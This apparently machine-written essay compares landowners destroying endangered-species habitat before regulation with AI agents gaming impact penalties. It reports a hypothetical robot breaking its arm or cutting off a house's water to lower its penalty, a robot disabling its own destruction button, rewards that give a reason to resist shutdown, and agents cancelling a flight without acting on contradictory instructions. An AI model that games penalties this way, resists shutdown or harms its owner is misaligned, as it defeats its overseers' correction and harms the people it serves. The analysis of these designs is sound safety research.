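On 14 July 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service published a rule that removes the definition of "harm", effective 14 September. According to the Federal Register, the agencies now read "take" to cover only acts aimed directly and intentionally at a particular animal. Under that reading, a private owner needs no permit under the Endangered Species Act to alter habitat, even where a listed species lives. Separate limits still apply to what federal agencies do, fund or authorise.

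Conservation groups sued on the day of publication (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration*, 2026), and state governments sued on 9 September. As of 17 October, the courts had not finally decided whether dropping the definition was lawful, according to Jones's *ESA Legal Challenges Test Species Protections* (2026).

If the change is permanent, owners lose their reason to clear land before woodpeckers arrive, because they can clear it just as easily afterwards. The birds also lose the protection that created that incentive. If owners expect a court or a later government to restore the definition, they have a stronger reason to cut now than they did before the change. They can legally clear land today, including stands that already have woodpeckers, and may not be able to in a few years.

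### From pine forests to artificial agents

A forest owner and the parcel robot have the same basic reason to destroy an option. Each faces a charge that depends on something it controls, and loses less by removing that thing early than by keeping it. The forest evidence also suggests that the size of the incentive matters. Owners cut early when housing a colony was most expensive. There was little sign of early cutting after the agency relaxed its demands, or among owners who could earn money from an occupied forest.

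Under the charge, a landowner loses income that would have paid for other things, and the Fish and Wildlife Service can't change the price of timber. An artificial agent loses only reward, a number that its designer calculates and can calculate differently without making the agent any poorer. A designer therefore has more ways than a regulator to remove the incentive to destroy options. The designer may also know exactly what the agent could do at the start, whereas a forest owner usually knows more about the land than the agency does.

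The share of owners who cleared their land is a poor estimate of how often agents would destroy their own abilities. People have reasons to keep a forest besides timber income. In the 1990s survey, owners who lived on their forest land cut their trees about nine years later than those who lived elsewhere. An agent that maximises only task reward minus a penalty has no such reasons and will take any gain, however small, if it can find the action that produces it. But a learning agent may never find that action, since it has no trade association guide to follow as landowners did.

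The charge is also more certain for the robot than for landowners. Most owners of old pines could reasonably hope that no woodpecker would ever arrive, but a penalty on every change in attainable value reduces the parcel robot's reward each time it goes to the kitchen.

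## What corrections have economists proposed?

Economists have proposed that regulators weaken a forest owner's reason to clear land early by changing the size of the charge, its timing or the event that triggers it. Most of these remedies have side effects.

In the earlier example, an owner with an empty stand of pines had a 10 per cent chance of losing $100,000 of timber income to a woodpecker colony, an expected loss of $10,000. Suppose cutting now instead of next period costs this owner $6,000. The owner then cuts and comes out $4,000 ahead. A colony is worth $150,000 to the public, which is more than the timber, so the owner and the public together would be better off if the owner waited.

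The table shows how three remedies change the owner's choice. The restriction is the one that applied until September 2026.

| Rule | What the remedy corrects | Expected loss from keeping the stand | Cost of cutting early | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction only | – | $10,000 | $6,000 | Cut |
| Government repays 30% of the loss | Size | $7,000 | $6,000 | Cut |
| Government repays 50% of the loss | Size | $5,000 | $6,000 | Keep |
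| Safe Harbor agreement | Trigger | $0 | $6,000 | Keep |
| $15,000 charge on cutting early | Trigger | $10,000 | $21,000 | Keep |

### Paying the owner

Compensation reduces what the owner loses if the birds arrive. In the example, the owner keeps the stand if the government repays more than 40 per cent of the lost income, and a smaller payment does not change the owner's decision. Byl found a similar pattern in a computer-based experiment for the 2015 dissertation. Strong financial incentives were the most effective policy for encouraging cooperation, but weak ones were surprisingly ineffective.

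The 40 per cent threshold is specific to this owner. An owner who dislikes risk needs more, and one who can cut early at almost no cost needs nearly full compensation. An agency that can't tell these owners apart has to offer all of them the higher rate or accept that some will cut.

The basis for the payment also matters. Innes (2000), in *The Economics of Takings and Compensation*, models owners who can change their land's value to the public before the government takes it, and finds that payments tied to the land's private value generally don't lead to efficient land use. Suppose the pine owner can spend $950 on fertiliser that adds $1,000 to the value of the timber. Because there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody will ever cut the trees, the fertiliser is worth only $900 on average. But an owner who expects full repayment for lost timber will get the $1,000 either way, so they buy the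 fertiliser. They have no reason to clear out young hardwoods to attract woodpeckers, since a colony would bring them no profit.

Payments tied to the land's value to the public lead to efficient choices. If the government pays $150,000 for a colony, the owner gains $50,000 when one arrives. If clearing out the hardwoods would double the chance of a colony, the owner would spend up to $5,000 to do it, which is what the extra chance is worth to the owner and the public combined. But each colony then costs the government $150,000 instead of $100,000, and raising taxes has a cost to the economy beyond the money raised. Innes finds that where that cost matters, an efficient scheme creates the right incentives with as little public money as possible.

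The total cost of compensation might still be modest. Frank and colleagues found that the Endangered Species Act may have reduced the value of only an extremely small number of plots, although they don't rule out large effects in a few tightly constrained land markets. Offering compensation would also attract claims that nobody has a reason to make today.

The Act doesn't require compensation, and the courts seldom do. Jason Shogren and Gregory Parkhurst write in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012) that the Supreme Court requires the government to pay only if a regulation singles out a vulnerable minority, leaves the owner with no viable use of the land or physically occupies it. But voluntary payments are common. A survey counted at least 400 state incentive programmes by 2001, covering about 70 million private acres. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation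 group, has paid about 180 ranchers more than $200,000 for livestock killed by wolves.

Landowners and conservationists are each divided over compensation. Shogren and Parkhurst report that some landowners would accept it, while others fear it would give the government more control over their land. Some conservationists support payments to stop owners from destroying habitat. Others expect Congress to require compensation and then not fund it, which would leave the agency unable to restrict anyone.

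### Who has to find the birds?

The owner's expected loss also depends on the chance that the agency finds the colony. If that chance were 50 per cent instead of 100, the expected loss would fall to $5,000 and the owner would keep the stand. More inspectors would therefore lead to more early cutting, unless something else changed too.

Owners can lower the chance of discovery by keeping biologists out. According to the law professor Jonathan Adler, many landowners surveyed about the protected mouse seem to have refused access because they feared restrictions if one was found. In *Endangered Species Conservation on Private Land*, Polasky, Doremus and Rettig (1997) trace this refusal to the same cause as early clearing, since an owner who expects a restriction gains both by making the land less valuable for conservation and by hiding what lives there. They find that compensation corrects many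 of these incentives. In *Takings, Compensation and Endangered Species Protection on Private Lands*, Innes, Polasky and Tschirhart (1998) also treat compensation as affecting owners' willingness to collect and share information.

But payments create an information problem too, because owners know better than the agency what a colony would cost them. Suppose one owner would lose $40,000 and another $100,000. If the agency can't tell which is which, it can offer both $100,000 and overpay the first by $60,000, or offer both $40,000 and protect only the first owner's stand. Shogren and Tschirhart (1999) describe this trade-off, in which lower payments limit what owners can gain from private information but also protect fewer acres. They suggest, among other things, a market in which owners sell rights to critical habitat. Private appraisers would judge the habitat's quality, and any information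 the buyer didn't need would stay confidential.

A regulator can also make the owner responsible for supplying the facts. For example, an owner might have to let biologists survey a stand before getting permission to cut it. Polasky and Doremus studied species policy on private land under imperfect information in a 1998 paper, *When the Truth Hurts*. With a survey requirement, owners could no longer escape a restriction by refusing access, but they could still clear land before the birds arrive. The hypothetical stand has no birds, so the survey would find none and the owner could cut it.

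Lueck and Michael suggest that development permits can reduce pre-emption by raising the cost of clearing early. This works only if the permit adds more to the cost of cutting now than to the cost of cutting later. A $5,000 survey that every owner needs before any harvest barely changes when they cut. To stop the owner in the example, the regulator would need the power to refuse permission to cut an empty stand that woodpeckers could use.

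### Fixing the duty at its present level

Under a Safe Harbor agreement, a landowner keeps or improves habitat, and the government promises not to impose new restrictions if more animals arrive. The owner's duty stays at the level it had when the agreement began, called the baseline. An owner who started with two colonies must keep protecting two, and an owner who started with none may later cut any stand that a new colony has moved into.

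A bird's arrival therefore no longer triggers a restriction. The owner in the example now expects to lose nothing by keeping the stand, so even a small cost of cutting early is enough to prevent early cutting. The government doesn't have to repay lost timber income or find out how much each owner would lose.

Under Safe Harbor agreements, new colonies have no lasting protection. Suppose two owners have stands like the one in the example, and cutting early costs one $6,000 and the other $15,000. With only the restriction, the first owner cuts and the second keeps the stand, where any colony that arrives is permanently protected. If both have Safe Harbor agreements, both keep their stands and twice as many colonies arrive on average, but either owner is allowed to cut next period. Safe Harbor leaves more colonies in the end only if more than half of the new ones survive the owners' later decisions.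 An agency could do better by offering agreements only to owners who would otherwise cut, but it usually can't identify them, and both owners want the assurance.

Langpap (2002), in *Voluntary Conservation of Endangered Species*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of bargaining between a landowner and a regulator. If future requirements are very uncertain, the two may fail to agree without an assurance. Offering one can increase conservation under conditions that Langpap considers likely in practice, but conservation still falls short of the best possible level and may be lower than under regulation. The outcome depends on the likelihood of regulation, each side's bargaining power and whether development is irreversible. For instance, an owner who thinks regulation is unlikely has little reason to give up anything for protection against it. Langpap and Wu (2004), in *Voluntary conservation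 of endangered species*, also examine when conservation depends on regulatory assurances.

The evidence is more encouraging than the theory, at least in the short run. Harvesting fell among Safe Harbor members, and in Byl's experiment, Safe Harbor worked better than strict regulation for both landowners and endangered species. But the dissertation describes the programme's effect on habitat destruction as modest, and the fall in harvesting doesn't show how many new colonies will still have trees in thirty years.

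The government removed its definition of "harm" in 2026, which also gives landowners less reason to join. If the government no longer restricts changes to habitat on private land, a promise not to restrict them is valuable only because a court or a later government might restore the old rule.

### Money posted in advance

An *environmental bond* is a deposit that a firm or landowner pays before doing something risky and loses if damage follows. Bottle deposits work similarly, as do the guarantees mining companies provide for restoring land.

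In *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, Perrings starts with activities that nobody has tried before, so there is no basis for listing the possible outcomes or estimating how likely they are. The only information comes from research done before the activity begins, and the question is how to give the firm a reason to do that research.

Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, propose that a firm post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage its activity could do. The bond is held in an escrow account that earns interest. The firm gets the bond back, with part of the interest, once it can show that the damage hasn't happened and won't. If the damage does happen, the bond pays for repairs and compensates the people harmed. This moves the burden of proof from the public to the firm, which has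 to show that its activity is safe.

For example, suppose a factory owner posts a $10 million bond and borrows at a rate five percentage points above the interest on the account, so the bond costs the owner $500,000 a year. If a $400,000 study shows that the damage can't exceed $4 million, the regulator returns $6 million, which saves the owner $300,000 a year and covers the cost of the study in sixteen months.

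A bond mainly changes when a firm pays. The regulator already holds the money when the damage occurs, so the firm can't avoid paying by going bankrupt first. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, explains that such guarantees are needed because firms have abandoned so many environmental obligations. A fine of the same amount would give a solvent firm a similar reason to be careful, but a firm with no assets could ignore it.

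Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, identify three obstacles to using environmental bonds: liquidity, moral hazard and legal restrictions. Liquidity is a problem because a small firm or a farmer may be unable to raise a bond that covers the worst case, even if the activity is safe and the money would eventually be returned. Moral hazard arises when one side can't check what the other does. Their example is farm pollution. When fertiliser from a hundred fields runs into one river, a regulator can't easily tell which farmer should lose a deposit. The regulator may also be tempted to keep deposits that it ought to return.

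They draw a comparison with labour economics, where an employer could in principle demand a deposit from each worker as a guarantee of effort. One alternative they consider is a wage that rises with time in the job, so that a worker caught shirking loses future pay instead of a deposit. The same idea could help a landowner who has no spare cash. If the government promised the pine owner $5,000 next period if the stand was still there, cutting early would cost $11,000 and the owner would wait. The government would have to pay whether or not any woodpeckers came.

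A bond can cause pre-emptive destruction if the regulator requires it of everyone who owns the asset. Suppose every owner of old pines has to post $15,000 and loses it by cutting early. Once the bond is in place, the owner in the example keeps the stand. But if tying up the money costs 5 per cent a year for five years, the bond adds $3,750 to the cost of keeping the stand. Before the scheme starts, the owner therefore compares a $6,000 cost of cutting with an expected loss of $13,750 from keeping the stand, and has a stronger reason to cut than if no bond were planned. Costanza and Perrings avoid this problem by attaching the bond to the risky activity, so a firm that doesn't go ahead posts no bond.

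Cornwell and Costanza (1994) studied flexible bonds with an interactive computer game. The game can show how players respond to the incentive, but it is weaker evidence about liquidity because players don't have to borrow real money.

### Setting the date before the announcement

If people can anticipate a charge, they have time to avoid it. In early 2006 the Fish and Wildlife Service released a map of woodpecker clusters around Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, and said it would identify more habitat. Adler reports that the city issued 368 logging permits in the next eight months but few building permits, so most of these owners were not clearing land to build. Shogren and Tschirhart describe a firm owned by the businessman Ross Perot that hired workers to destroy hundreds of acres of oak and juniper where the golden-cheeked warbler lived, a few days before the agency listed the bird.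 In Tucson, the government published its proposed owl habitat months before it imposed any restrictions, which Adler thinks gave owners ample time to respond.

The remedy is to base the charge on the land's condition at a past *reference date*. If in June the government announces a $15,000 charge on cutting old pines and applies it to every stand that existed the previous January, an owner who cuts in July still has to pay.

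Payments for avoided deforestation need a similar date, because they reward a landowner or a country for clearing less than a reference amount. Suppose a farmer usually clears 10 hectares a year, and a new scheme will pay $500 for each hectare below the reference in each of the next five years. If this year's clearing sets the reference, the farmer can clear 20 hectares now and collect an extra $25,000 over the life of the scheme without protecting any more forest. The farmer can't change the reference if it is the average of the past five years' clearing.

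A fixed reference becomes less accurate over time. The scheme may pay a farmer who has no forest left for not clearing any, while a neighbour who has never cleared a hectare gets nothing for protecting a whole forest. Updating the reference every five years would keep it more current but bring back the incentive to clear. Clearing one more hectare today costs the farmer $500 in lost payment, but it also raises the next five-year average by a fifth of a hectare, which is worth $100 a year, or $500 over the following five years. Without discounting, the farmer gains nothing by protecting that hectare.

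Using a past date also requires reliable records of what was there, such as old aerial photographs, and people may think it unfair to be charged for something that was legal when they did it. Basing payments on a past date is less controversial than basing charges on one, because nobody loses money they already had. The rushes in North Carolina and Texas show why the date matters, but none of those rules used an earlier date, so they don't show whether one would work.

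Rewarding people for acting early is another way to correct timing. *Supply, Demand, and Uncertainty* examines a policy that encourages voluntary conservation before a species is listed. The policy's incentives may move the species closer to the listing threshold and make it less certain whether it will be listed. The proposed corrections are bonuses for early participants, credits with different weights, and a limited period in which owners can join.

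### Charging whether or not the birds are there

The owner in the example clears the stand because the restriction applies only when woodpeckers are present. A charge on clearing any suitable stand would remove the advantage of clearing it before they arrive.

The charge in the table is $15,000, the public's expected loss when the stand disappears. A charge of just over $4,000 would stop this owner, but the full amount also leads to the right decision when an owner has a good reason to clear early. Suppose a developer's offer makes clearing now $7,000 more profitable than waiting, ignoring the woodpeckers. Keeping the stand gives a 10 per cent chance of a colony worth $50,000 more than the timber, so it is worth only $5,000 to the owner and the public combined, and the owner should accept the offer. With the charge, the owner pays $15,000 but gains $7,000 from the sale and avoids an expected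 loss of $10,000, so accepting is still profitable.

Like the shadow tax, this charge applies only to closing the option before anyone knows whether it will be needed. If the regulator charges the same amount for cutting in either period, most of the effect disappears, because an owner who waits will probably pay it anyway. The charge then discourages early cutting only because an owner who waits might be restricted, and so never cut or pay. The charge would have to exceed $40,000 to save the stand.

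In 1998 the writer Gregg Easterbrook suggested that for every acre someone developed, another acre should be bought and conserved. Shogren and Parkhurst calculate that a fee of $1,000 an acre on the roughly 1.5 million acres developed each year would raise about $1.5 billion for conservation. The fee applies whether or not any protected species is present, so a builder can't avoid it by driving the animals away first. But it is the same this year and next year, so it gives the builder little reason to wait. It would also be far too high for forestry, because on the 200 acres that one woodpecker colony needs, it would come to $200,000, as much as the highest estimate of what housing a colony costs the owner.

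A charge that is the same with or without woodpeckers can't replace the restriction either. If the government replaced the restriction with a $15,000 charge for cutting any old stand, the owner would have no reason to hurry. But when a colony arrived, the owner could pay the $15,000, cut the trees and keep the other $85,000. A charge high enough to prevent that would also stop owners from cutting the nine stands in ten that never attract a woodpecker.

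## Do those corrections work for artificial agents?

Most of the economists' remedies have close counterparts in penalty design, and the parcel robot is simple enough to test them on. As before, the robot makes two round trips to the kitchen, its only auxiliary goal is to fill a kettle, and it can break or slow the arm it would use for this.

The test is harder if the robot can also use its wheels to ram a water valve in the hall permanently shut. Nobody could then fill the kettle, so the robot's attainable value would fall to zero, just as it does when the arm breaks, but the owner would now have no water.

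The table gives the total penalty for each plan, with a weight of 1 and no discounting. The robot has a reason to do damage wherever a penalty in the last three columns is lower than the one under "Leave everything alone".

| What the designer penalizes | Leave everything alone | Break the arm | Slow the arm | Jam the valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change from step to step | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
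| Any difference from a fixed baseline | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Any shortfall from a fixed baseline | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Every change, assuming the original abilities | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Any difference from a fixed baseline, assuming the original abilities | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| One comparison with inaction, at the end of the plan | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every change in what the owner can do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

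The last row assumes that the owner is in the kitchen and fills the kettle by hand.

### A baseline that stays put

A past reference date stops landowners from improving their position after an announcement. For artificial agents, the counterpart is a baseline that the agent can't change, either the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. If the agent breaks its own arm, the penalty is still measured against a state in which the arm works.

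Unless the designer counts only shortfalls, the robot still gains by slowing the arm. It would also gain by breaking the arm in a job where the attainable value never fell below the baseline and averaged more than twice the baseline.

A baseline of inaction since the start catches delayed damage, but it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. Krakovna suggested a variant that restarts the imagined inaction whenever the agent earns a task reward, so that finished work becomes part of the baseline. The parcel robot example shows the drawback. If the robot earns a reward at each delivery, the baseline restarts in the kitchen, and the penalty for leaving everything alone is 1.2. If the robot breaks its arm first, it receives a penalty of 0.5 at the first delivery, and the broken arm then becomes part of the baseline. Updating a deforestation reference every five years has the same flaw.

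Some recent designs still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the usual reasons and compares the agent's own estimated values with and without an action. The penalty is meant to cover only negative effects, but a stepwise penalty on losses still gives the parcel robot a reason to break its arm. Overman and Bayati say AUP's use of absolute changes helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities, but the first row of the table shows that it can also create such an incentive.

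### As if the arm still worked

A charge on clearing old pines whether or not woodpeckers are present leaves the owner nothing to gain by keeping the birds away. For an agent, the designer would compute the penalty as if the agent had kept its original abilities. In Armstrong's formula, this means replacing *A*, the agent's present set of actions, with the set it started with, *A*₀:

penalty = *f*(*μ*, *A*₀, *s*, *s′*)

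The robot can no longer reduce its penalty by breaking or slowing its arm, but it is also no longer penalized for breaking it. If the robot would travel slightly faster without the arm's weight, it has a reason to get rid of the arm.

The valve is a worse problem. It belongs to the house, so a penalty calculated as if the arm works still counts the kettle as impossible to fill once the water is off. The robot is penalized 0.5 once and avoids the 1.6 it would otherwise have incurred. Before the correction, it could have avoided the same amount by breaking its own arm, but now it has to cut off the owner's water. The designer can't fix this by ignoring the valve too, because the penalty is meant to prevent damage to the house.

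Combining the original abilities with a fixed baseline removes the incentive to break the arm, slow it or jam the valve. But the robot can still bring its penalty to zero if it can hold its attainable value at 0.5 in both rooms by turning the valve down so that the kettle fills slowly. Counting only shortfalls removes this incentive too, but loses the protection that AUP gets from counting gains.

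The designer also has to decide which abilities were original. The mathematics can't settle this because, as Armstrong himself observed, a lost action can equally be written as a change of state. An arm is clearly part of the robot, but a borrowed ladder or a password might belong to either the robot or the world. If the designer counts the ladder as part of the robot, the robot is still penalized for what it could do with a ladder after returning it. If not, returning the ladder early becomes another way to lower the penalty.

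A penalty based on *A*₀ also misses new abilities, such as those a robot gains by fitting itself with a second arm. A designer could instead calculate attainable values using every action the agent has now or had at the start. Giving up an action would then never lower those values, and acquiring one could still raise them. There seems to be no published test of such a penalty.

### One charge at the start

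An environmental bond makes a firm pay before it acts. The nearest counterpart, which Krakovna also mentioned in 2020, is a single penalty computed at the start from two simulated futures, one in which the agent carries out its plan and one in which it does nothing:

penalty = *β* × |attainable value after the plan − attainable value after inaction|

Because the parcel robot ends where it began, its penalty is zero if it leaves everything alone and 0.5 if it breaks its arm, so it has no reason to do any damage.

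Like a bankrupt firm, an agent can be out of reach by the time the damage appears. If it drops a vase from a tall building and its episode ends before the vase lands, no later penalty can apply. A penalty fixed at the start can still apply, provided that the simulation runs past the landing. Small firms can struggle to find the cash for a deposit, but agents don't have this problem because the designer only subtracts a number.

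The result depends heavily on when the designer makes the comparison. If the robot's job ended in the kitchen, leaving everything alone would incur a penalty of 0.4, and slowing the arm would bring it back to zero. Comparing only at the end also misses whatever the agent did before then. Picking the moment at random avoids that problem, but the average penalties are then a quarter of those for a fixed baseline and stay in the same order, so the robot again has an incentive to slow the arm.

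The designer must model how the whole environment would behave under the agent's plan, which requires much more than simulating inaction alone. The agent must also keep to the plan. If it learns something and changes its plan, and the designer recomputes the penalty from the new state, the baseline moves again and the penalty no longer counts damage done before the change.

### Why compensation doesn't carry over

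Compensation replaces income that a landowner has lost, but an agent's penalty is a term in its designer's formula, so refunding half of it is the same as halving its weight. If the designer refunded only the penalties on a robot with a working arm, the refund would have to exceed 69 per cent before the robot scored better by keeping the arm than by breaking it. That refund would also apply to the penalties for any vases the robot smashed. A designer who could tell the harmless changes from the breakages could stop penalizing the harmless ones instead of refunding penalties.

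Rewarding the agent for keeping an option is a closer match. If the robot earns a reward of 0.3 per move while its arm works, its net penalty falls from 1.6 to 0.4, just below the 0.5 penalty for breaking the arm. But an idle robot would also earn 0.3 per move for as long as it stayed switched on, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

*RLVP* (2026), which sets out design rules for penalties in reinforcement learning, pairs each penalty with a credit for complying. Removing the credit slowed learning and made it less stable. The credit teaches the agent what to do instead, but it doesn't make up for a loss. In the same paper, training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero on every run. One of its rules is that designers should penalize acts and never omissions, so the parcel robot could lose its arm by not oiling it and receive no penalty.

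### Measuring what people can still do

These corrections all measure the robot's options, whereas a regulator protects woodpeckers for the public. An alternative is to track facts about the world instead of abilities. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong compares the expected values of many such facts with what they would be if the robot had done nothing from the start. Walking to the kitchen doesn't change whether the taps work, so the parcel robot has no ongoing penalty to escape. The penalty also counts damage by any second machine the robot builds, because it applies regardless of who changed the facts.

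The other route is to measure people's options. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give a robot no task reward and have it favour actions that increase what people can achieve. They refine the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). For each goal a person might have, *C* is the discounted probability that the person attains it, given how people actually behave. The person's power, in bits, is

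*I* = log₂ of the sum over goals of *C*^*ζ*

With *ζ* = 2, someone who can choose freely between four certain outcomes has 2 bits of power. Someone choosing between two coin tosses, with four possible results at even odds, has none. Power across people is

*P* = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−*ξI*)

The parameter *ξ* controls how strongly the robot protects those with the fewest options. Suppose *ξ* is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so that *P* is zero. If the robot took away one person's last choice and gave the other unlimited power, *P* would still be zero, so the robot would gain nothing from the trade. This rule would have given some protection to Krutilla's canoeists, who were outvoted on one river after another.

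The robot tries to keep long-term power high and is not penalized for changes, so it avoids no penalty by breaking its own arm. If the owner relies on the arm, breaking it makes the robot do worse on its objective. The robot may ask for confirmation before irreversible acts. In one simple model, where people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and discount the future by 1 per cent a step, the robot acts after one order and one confirmation.

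Heitzig and Potham are unusual in working out when an agent would restrict itself. For example, a robot with two unlabelled buttons might respond to either one by making tea or by sweeping, so a cautious owner can't count on getting either task done. If the robot commits to making tea for one button and sweeping for the other, it has fewer choices and the owner has more. Their 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the owner's beliefs, a robot that fully maximizes their measure can never lose by such a commitment and usually gains. This self-restriction is welcome because the gain comes from what the owner can now do, not from a smaller penalty.

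The 2025 version is less reassuring because its robot assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Removing an action can therefore raise their expectations but never lower them. By that logic, a robot might also disable an arm that people fear, if feeling safer was worth more to them than the arm's help.

The measure does not reliably make a robot accept shutdown. In the 2026 analysis, the robot usually lets people pause it, but for most parameter values it disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. The measure can also reward a robot for leaving people with false beliefs about each other if those beliefs make them cooperate better.

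The hardest part is estimating people's options. The robot needs a model of the world, a list of possible goals and a prediction of how people pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham tested their learning method in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, opened the door and moved out of the way. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and one door, and it measured whether the robot would help without testing whether it would limit itself. The 2026 paper leaves estimation in large worlds to later work and warns that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of people.

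The constraint on harm in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also gives the parcel robot no penalty to escape, because none builds up over the job. The paper contrasts its approach with earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which the agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can within an allowed loss of task performance.

### An off switch ranked above low impact

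Counting gains as well as losses is what makes a fixed baseline reward a slower arm, and AUP counts gains largely to protect the off switch. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, protects the switch separately. ("Corrigible" agents let people correct them or shut them down.) In each round, the assistant can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. Its score is a weighted sum of five terms:

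| Term | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unapproved or switching itself off | 34 |
| Off switch | Minus the change in the probability that the switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change across a set of auxiliary measures | 21 |
| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The weights in the table are made up, but they meet Nayebi's conditions if the smallest possible impact above zero is 0.1. The low-impact weight must be more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 times the task weight, so that no task reward justifies even the smallest impact. The truthfulness weight must exceed half the low-impact weight plus the task weight, which is 11.5. The deference weight must exceed the truthfulness weight plus that 11.5, which is 33.5.

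A separate term for the switch matters because averaging it with other measures would dilute the penalty for disabling it. An agent that disables the switch loses 23 points with a separate term, but would lose only 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7 points if the switch were one of thirty auxiliary measures.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has the least possible impact. If the agent has learned the terms imperfectly, the probability of failure is at most a constant times the combined error. With the example weights, the constant is about 11, so a combined error of 0.01 points allows a failure rate of up to 11 per cent. Larger weights widen the safety margins but also magnify errors in the terms they multiply.

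The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. It requires a discount factor below one-third in the best case, and below 0.05 when the smallest impact is 0.1. For discount factors above these limits, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards. An agent with a discount factor below these limits hardly plans ahead. At 0.05, the parcel robot would keep its arm even under AUP's stepwise penalty, because later penalties would have almost no weight.

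Nayebi calls the low-impact term an extension of AUP, but its auxiliary measures are functions of the state that are computed without searching for the agent's best policy. By Armstrong's argument, the agent then gains nothing by giving up actions. It could gain if a designer chose a measure such as "the robot is able to fill the kettle". Even then, the robot would have to propose breaking its arm and wait for approval, and an attentive owner would refuse. The protection therefore comes mostly from the robot's deference, which requires people to approve every action.

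If a separate term protects the switch, the low-impact term could count only shortfalls from a fixed baseline, though Nayebi doesn't discuss this combination. Counting only shortfalls gave the parcel robot no reason to do damage, but the agent could still acquire other kinds of power without penalty.

The results are proofs and don't include a test of an agent that can disable its own abilities. Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

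### Labels for actions that can't be undone

Recent work on agents built on language models often labels actions directly instead of using attainable values. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that these agents call into five classes. The tools include commands for editing files and sending messages.

| Label | Can the agent undo it? | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
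| R0 | Nothing to undo | Act | 333 |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | It can make up for it at a known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Only with outside help or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | 115 |

A label attaches to the act, so an agent can't lower the labels on its later acts by giving up abilities now. R3 also covers changes to access and credentials, so an agent would have to ask before revoking its own access to a database. But if it let a password expire, there would be no act to label.

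Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see where a gate based on the labels would have stopped for approval. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a specific action. The gate would have stopped all 29 of those actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have stopped for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. All eleven extra catches depended on treating a web request as a possible data leak, so they are evidence for that choice more than for the labels. The labels are still drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 matched.

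Their recovery tests bear on which baseline a penalty should use. After an agent edited a file, a second writer changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes in all four variants of the test. A method that compared the three versions of the file removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state would likewise have a reason to erase a colleague's work.

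In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) train small models to act on similar labels. Each tool is labelled pure, read, write or destructive, and an agent must get confirmation before a destructive call. Training on correct examples raised one model's task success from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task and from 74 to 83 per cent in an online shop it had never seen. Adding penalties for bad examples did not help further. The habit of asking first transferred only partly, because a model that never saw the labels had tied it to particular tool names. Such an agent might ask before deleting an email but not before cancelling an order.

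### Do agents know when to stop?

A label helps only if the agent or its gate stops in time. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead. A model scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

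The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. On average the models carried out 80.6 per cent of the safe tasks correctly and held back on 59.1 per cent of the others. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so these scores may understate what current agents can do.

Models held back correctly about as often on tasks that involved changing something (58.5 per cent) as on tasks that asked only for information (61.8 per cent). Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared partway through a task, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output. Unlike the parcel robot, which destroys an option because it calculates that it will gain by doing so, these agents destroy options because they don't act on what they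 have read.

The benchmark's eight reasons to stop include missing details, conflicting evidence and failed tools. None involves an agent that could lower a later penalty by disabling itself. The replayed runs and the small-model training don't test for that either.
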